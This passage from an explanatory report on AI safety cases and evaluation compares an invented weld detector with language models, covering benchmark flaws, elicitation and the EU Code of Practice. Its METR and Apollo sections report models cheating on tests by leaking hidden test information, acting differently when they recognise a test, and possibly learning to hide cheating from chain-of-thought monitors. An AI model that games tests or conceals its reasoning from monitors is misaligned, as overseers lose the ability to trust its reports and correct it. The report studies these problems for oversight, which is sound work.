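For the invented weld record, a reviewer might propose the defeater that workshop cracks are easier to detect than real ones. The reviewer then asks for the results on cracks alone, which show that the detector missed 4 of the 10 archive cracks but only 3 of the 30 workshop cracks. The results for all defects don't reveal this difference, because the detector found 95% of archive defects and 96% of workshop defects. If both kinds of crack were equally easy to detect, a result at least this bad for the archive cracks would still occur by chance about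 5% of the time, so this is a warning rather than proof. If the difference is real, the detector misses about two in five of the plant's cracks, rather than the roughly one in six suggested by the combined figure. With 5 cracked welds in every 10,000, about 2 would reach the final check undetected. If that check missed them too, they alone would put the plant at twice its limit.

Psychologists have some evidence that this kind of prompt helps. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. The students were less biased when asked to consider how they would have judged each study if its result had been the opposite. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help much. They were judging a political question, so the effect could be smaller for engineers with a product to sell.

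Evidence from safety engineering is more limited. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments. This supports Leveson's concern, since the faults had survived into finished documents. It also shows that outside readers can find such faults. Neither study measured whether written counter-arguments help engineers find more hazards.

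The value of an independent review also depends on what the reviewer does, as the Nimrod adviser showed. A developer who chooses the counter-arguments may choose easy ones, so the plant should let the reviewer write some of them and request new breakdowns of the results. The summary table in the weld record did not show the problem with archive cracks, so the reviewer needed the result for each film to find it.

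## Applying the same demands to general-purpose models

A weld detector performs one task on one kind of image. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft a letter, write a program or spend hours on a task using other software. An assessor can still ask the developer to justify each metric, objective and test, but the developer cannot start from a single intended task because the model does not have one.

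Suppose the plant in the invented weld example wants a general-purpose model to summarise its inspection records. The plant can fill in much of what is missing by specifying this use. The operational design domain is then the plant's own records, and the most serious error is a summary that omits a dangerous defect. The plant can take 100 records that mention such a defect and count how many summaries mention it too.

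The model's developer cannot do this for every customer. It also has to defend much broader claims, such as "the model cannot give serious help with an attack". The weld detector's test conditions made 576 combinations, which was too many to test separately. A general-purpose model accepts any request in any language, so nobody can list all the combinations. A random sample of past conversations would show how people ordinarily use the model, but it would contain few attackers, and attackers try another approach when one fails.

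Free-form answers are also harder to mark. A detector's output can be checked against a label, but a summary can omit a crack reported in the source document even if every sentence in it is true. Marking requires writing a scheme and applying it to thousands of answers, and developers often use a second model for this.

The grader then has its own error rate. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. It will flag 5% of all answers if the tested model never gives a harmful one, and 5.85% if 1% of the answers are harmful, so the two scores are almost the same. People can recheck the flagged answers to remove the false alarms, but they also need to read a random sample of the others, just as the plant's radiographer reads some of the films that the detector clears. A grader built on a similar model may miss the same things as the model it is grading.

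### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers measure traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. A test of 500 multiple-choice questions about radiography may measure knowledge of radiography well but have low construct validity for the claim that a model's summaries leave out no defects.

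Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language-model benchmarks deal with this. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then examined these.

| What the benchmark or its paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it intends to measure | 78.2% |
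| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Scores answers at least partly with another model | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms, which makes a harmlessness score harder to justify in a safety case. The lack of statistical analysis also matters, because on a test of 100 questions, a difference between 80% and 84% could easily be due to chance.

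The choice of tasks can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review recommends defining the phenomenon being measured precisely, controlling for unrelated skills such as following a required format, sampling tasks representatively and analysing errors.

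The percentages are approximate because the experts had to make judgements. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which developers use in their safety decisions. The omitted benchmarks could be better or worse than those in the sample.

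### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified seems to have good construct validity because it tests whether models can fix real bugs. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems and removed the faulty ones they found.

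OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many faults remained. The audit covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, while others checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

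The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, and all the other problems were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models had the problems and their solutions in their training data because both are public, which is test-set leakage on a very large scale. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning recalled a detail from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. This does not prove that the rise came from memory, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

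OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter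 passed.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only sound tasks could score at most 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have lax tests that accept an incomplete fix. A model can also pass without solving the task itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

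OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so independent confirmation is useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

These faults affect safety decisions because OpenAI uses such results to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The dangerous error for a weld detector is a score that is too high, but for a test of dangerous capabilities it is a score that is too low, because the developer may then leave out safeguards that the model needs. Overly strict tests make scores too low, while leaked solutions and lax tests make them too high, and these errors may not cancel out.

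### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's 50% time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

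In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

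| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond METR's reliable range |

A simplified, invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those four tasks. Its time horizon is therefore below, above or exactly 16 hours, respectively. In METR's actual test, discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

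METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, roughly a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under it by the first estimate and over it by the other two. Fixing the scoring rule before the test, as METR had done, stops anyone from picking the most convenient result afterwards, but it doesn't make the rule correct. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could. Any undetected cheating would inflate all three figures.

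An assessor could draw a firmer conclusion about the model's behaviour. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. Even this conclusion applies only to the test conditions, since METR believes the prompts and task wording affect the rate.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But METR's own measurement contributed little to the conclusion. An assessor would want to see the scores OpenAI shared and find out whether the model had cheated on those tests too.

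The evaluation was also not fully independent, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Because the model cheated openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it, METR expects that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. Catching clumsy misconduct is weak evidence that anyone would catch subtle misconduct. METR recognises this, and would be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

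### Did the testers see everything the model can do?

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during a test. A weld detector gives the same result on the same film every time, but a language model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or succeed only with more time, better tools or several attempts. To claim that a model cannot do something, testers have to try at least as hard to make it succeed as the people they are worried about would.

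The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt. A tester who tries once will probably see the model fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts and 87% in 100. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one success. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on relevant examples, may also bring out abilities that no prompt would.

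If testers fail to elicit a capability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it unless they can describe what they tried. The assessor can ask how many attempts they made, which tools the model had, and whether they tested a version without its usual refusals. A developer should also leave a margin below any capability limit, because users may find better ways to elicit the capability after release.

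Duration is another condition that testers can get wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The company could learn this way because its own staff were the first users, an arrangement much like the early stages of shadow running in the weld example.

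### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test no longer shows what it would do in ordinary use. The weld detector has no comparable problem unless the test films look different from the plant's films.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published joint experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to avoid these actions and then tested them in more than 180 unfamiliar situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers raised this awareness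 and more frequent when they lowered it, so part of the improvement may exist only in tests.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. If a new version recognises 96%, the measured rate falls fivefold to 0.2%, but users whose requests the model never mistakes for tests would still see misbehaviour 5% of the time.

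The problem persists in newer models. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish how often this occurred. Testers can look for such reasoning and compare the model's behaviour with and without it, but a model might recognise a test without this appearing in its written reasoning. More realistic tests help. Monitoring the model in actual use also helps, because a failure there counts whether or not the model mistook the situation for a test.

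### Keeping the alarm out of the training objective

Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and training can stop it from doing so.

Suppose that in 1,000 training runs a model cheats 100 times, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90 of them. The developer then adds a penalty for every run that the monitor flags. After more training, the monitor flags only 9 runs in 1,000. The model may now cheat in 10 runs and reveal 9 of them, or it may still cheat in 100 and have learned to leave the evidence out of its reasoning in 91. Both outcomes reduce the penalty equally, and the developer cannot tell from the monitor's count which one occurred. This is an example of Goodhart's law. If the developer had kept the monitor out of the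 training objective, a fall from 90 to 9 would have been much better evidence that cheating had declined.

OpenAI's statement of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines advise against showing automated graders the model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, but only on the basis of what the model does. The guidelines also advise developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress.

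Those thresholds need care, because selecting models on a measure can make it unreliable even if training never uses it directly. A developer who keeps retraining until some version rarely mentions being in a test may have selected a version that still recognises tests but is less likely to say so. An assessor could ask how many versions the developer tried, as with the weld detector's validation scores, and whether a separate measure also showed less awareness of being tested.

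A model that uses software tools acts during training and can do damage if it escapes its restricted environment. The guidelines therefore extend the safety case to training, which may sound odd to a nuclear engineer because the weld detector can't hurt anyone while it is learning. They also cover containment and live monitoring, with an automatic pause if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

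A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work. Someone who did not help write the safety case would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in it, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the training run. The dissenting report resembles the written counter-arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. However, the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, so it is at least as important that the guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the case.

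*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed this kind of argument, holding that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that each safety case applies to a given context. A general-purpose model has many contexts, so its developer has to argue separately about training, internal use and public release.

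OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. This account shows that a process exists, but an outsider would need to read a completed case, including any run the reviewers stopped, to judge how well it works.

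### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that are separate from those for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

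The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation.

For each risk they identify, developers must work out scenarios of how it could lead to harm, then analyse the risk using model evaluations and other information. This resembles the first steps of a hazard analysis. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that developers commit to estimating how likely and how severe each risk is. This is harder than for a weld, because a plant can count its defective welds but nobody has a comparable record of attacks that a new model made possible.

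| Demand | Invented weld detector | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A hazard with a tolerable frequency | Risk scenarios for each systemic risk |
| Test conditions | Weld types, defects and films at the plant | The expected use and the abilities of likely attackers |
| Quality of the test | Independent, representative cases | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| Allowance for uncertainty | At least 90%, at 95% confidence | "Appropriate safety margins" |
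| Independence | A separate team holds the test films | External evaluators, with exemptions |

The Code's most distinctive demand concerns elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, under which developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods should match both what attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Possible measures include more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and different prompts.

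The scientific standards in the table come from METR's (2025) list of framework requirements, which also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test. The SWE-bench audits found problems with internal validity, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model showed a failure of external validity.

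Like British nuclear law, the Code mostly sets goals. Under it, developers should adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). This lets the standard rise as methods improve, but it gives an assessor little to judge against where the state of the art is poor. For a time, the industry's best benchmarks contained many broken tasks.

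The rule on external evaluators also has a gap. A developer doesn't need one if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. According to the wiki, this comparison is based partly on similar benchmark scores. Two models with the same score can fail in different ways, as the invented weld detectors B and C did, so the exemption could let a developer skip outside testing that might have found the difference.

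The Code covers models, not the complete AI systems that companies build with them. A plant that uses a compliant model to summarise inspection records would still have no evidence about whether the summaries omit cracks, so it would have to run its own test.

### Are benchmark thresholds good safety evidence?

Thresholds make developers decide in advance how they will respond to a given level of capability. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, so it added safeguards. Without a threshold, the company would have had to decide whether to add them while it was eager to release a finished model. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat,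 so they can show changes between versions that an occasional expert review would miss.

The weakness is that a threshold inherits every fault of the test behind it. OpenAI's leaders have since suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with perplexity as the basis for measurement, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the proposal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

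perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

The average in this formula is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they first train a language model. The proposal would therefore use an optimisation metric to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. That is less worrying than using it to show that the model is safe, since a lower loss usually means a more capable model. But according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity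 limit and still make its model much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

The case for thresholds is much stronger when a model crosses one than when it stays below. If a model completes a dangerous task in a sound test, it has the ability, and the developer has good reason to add safeguards. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it is also possible that the task was broken, the testers didn't try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperformed. Missing a capability could do far more harm to other people than a false alarm does to the developer, who loses time and money.

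A developer who wants to use a low score as safety evidence has to rule out other explanations for it. The developer could have experts solve the failed tasks to show they are possible, read the model's attempts for signs of cheating or deliberate failure, and pay an outside team to try to raise the score. If that team gets the model over the threshold in a week, the original score was low because the first testers put in too little effort.
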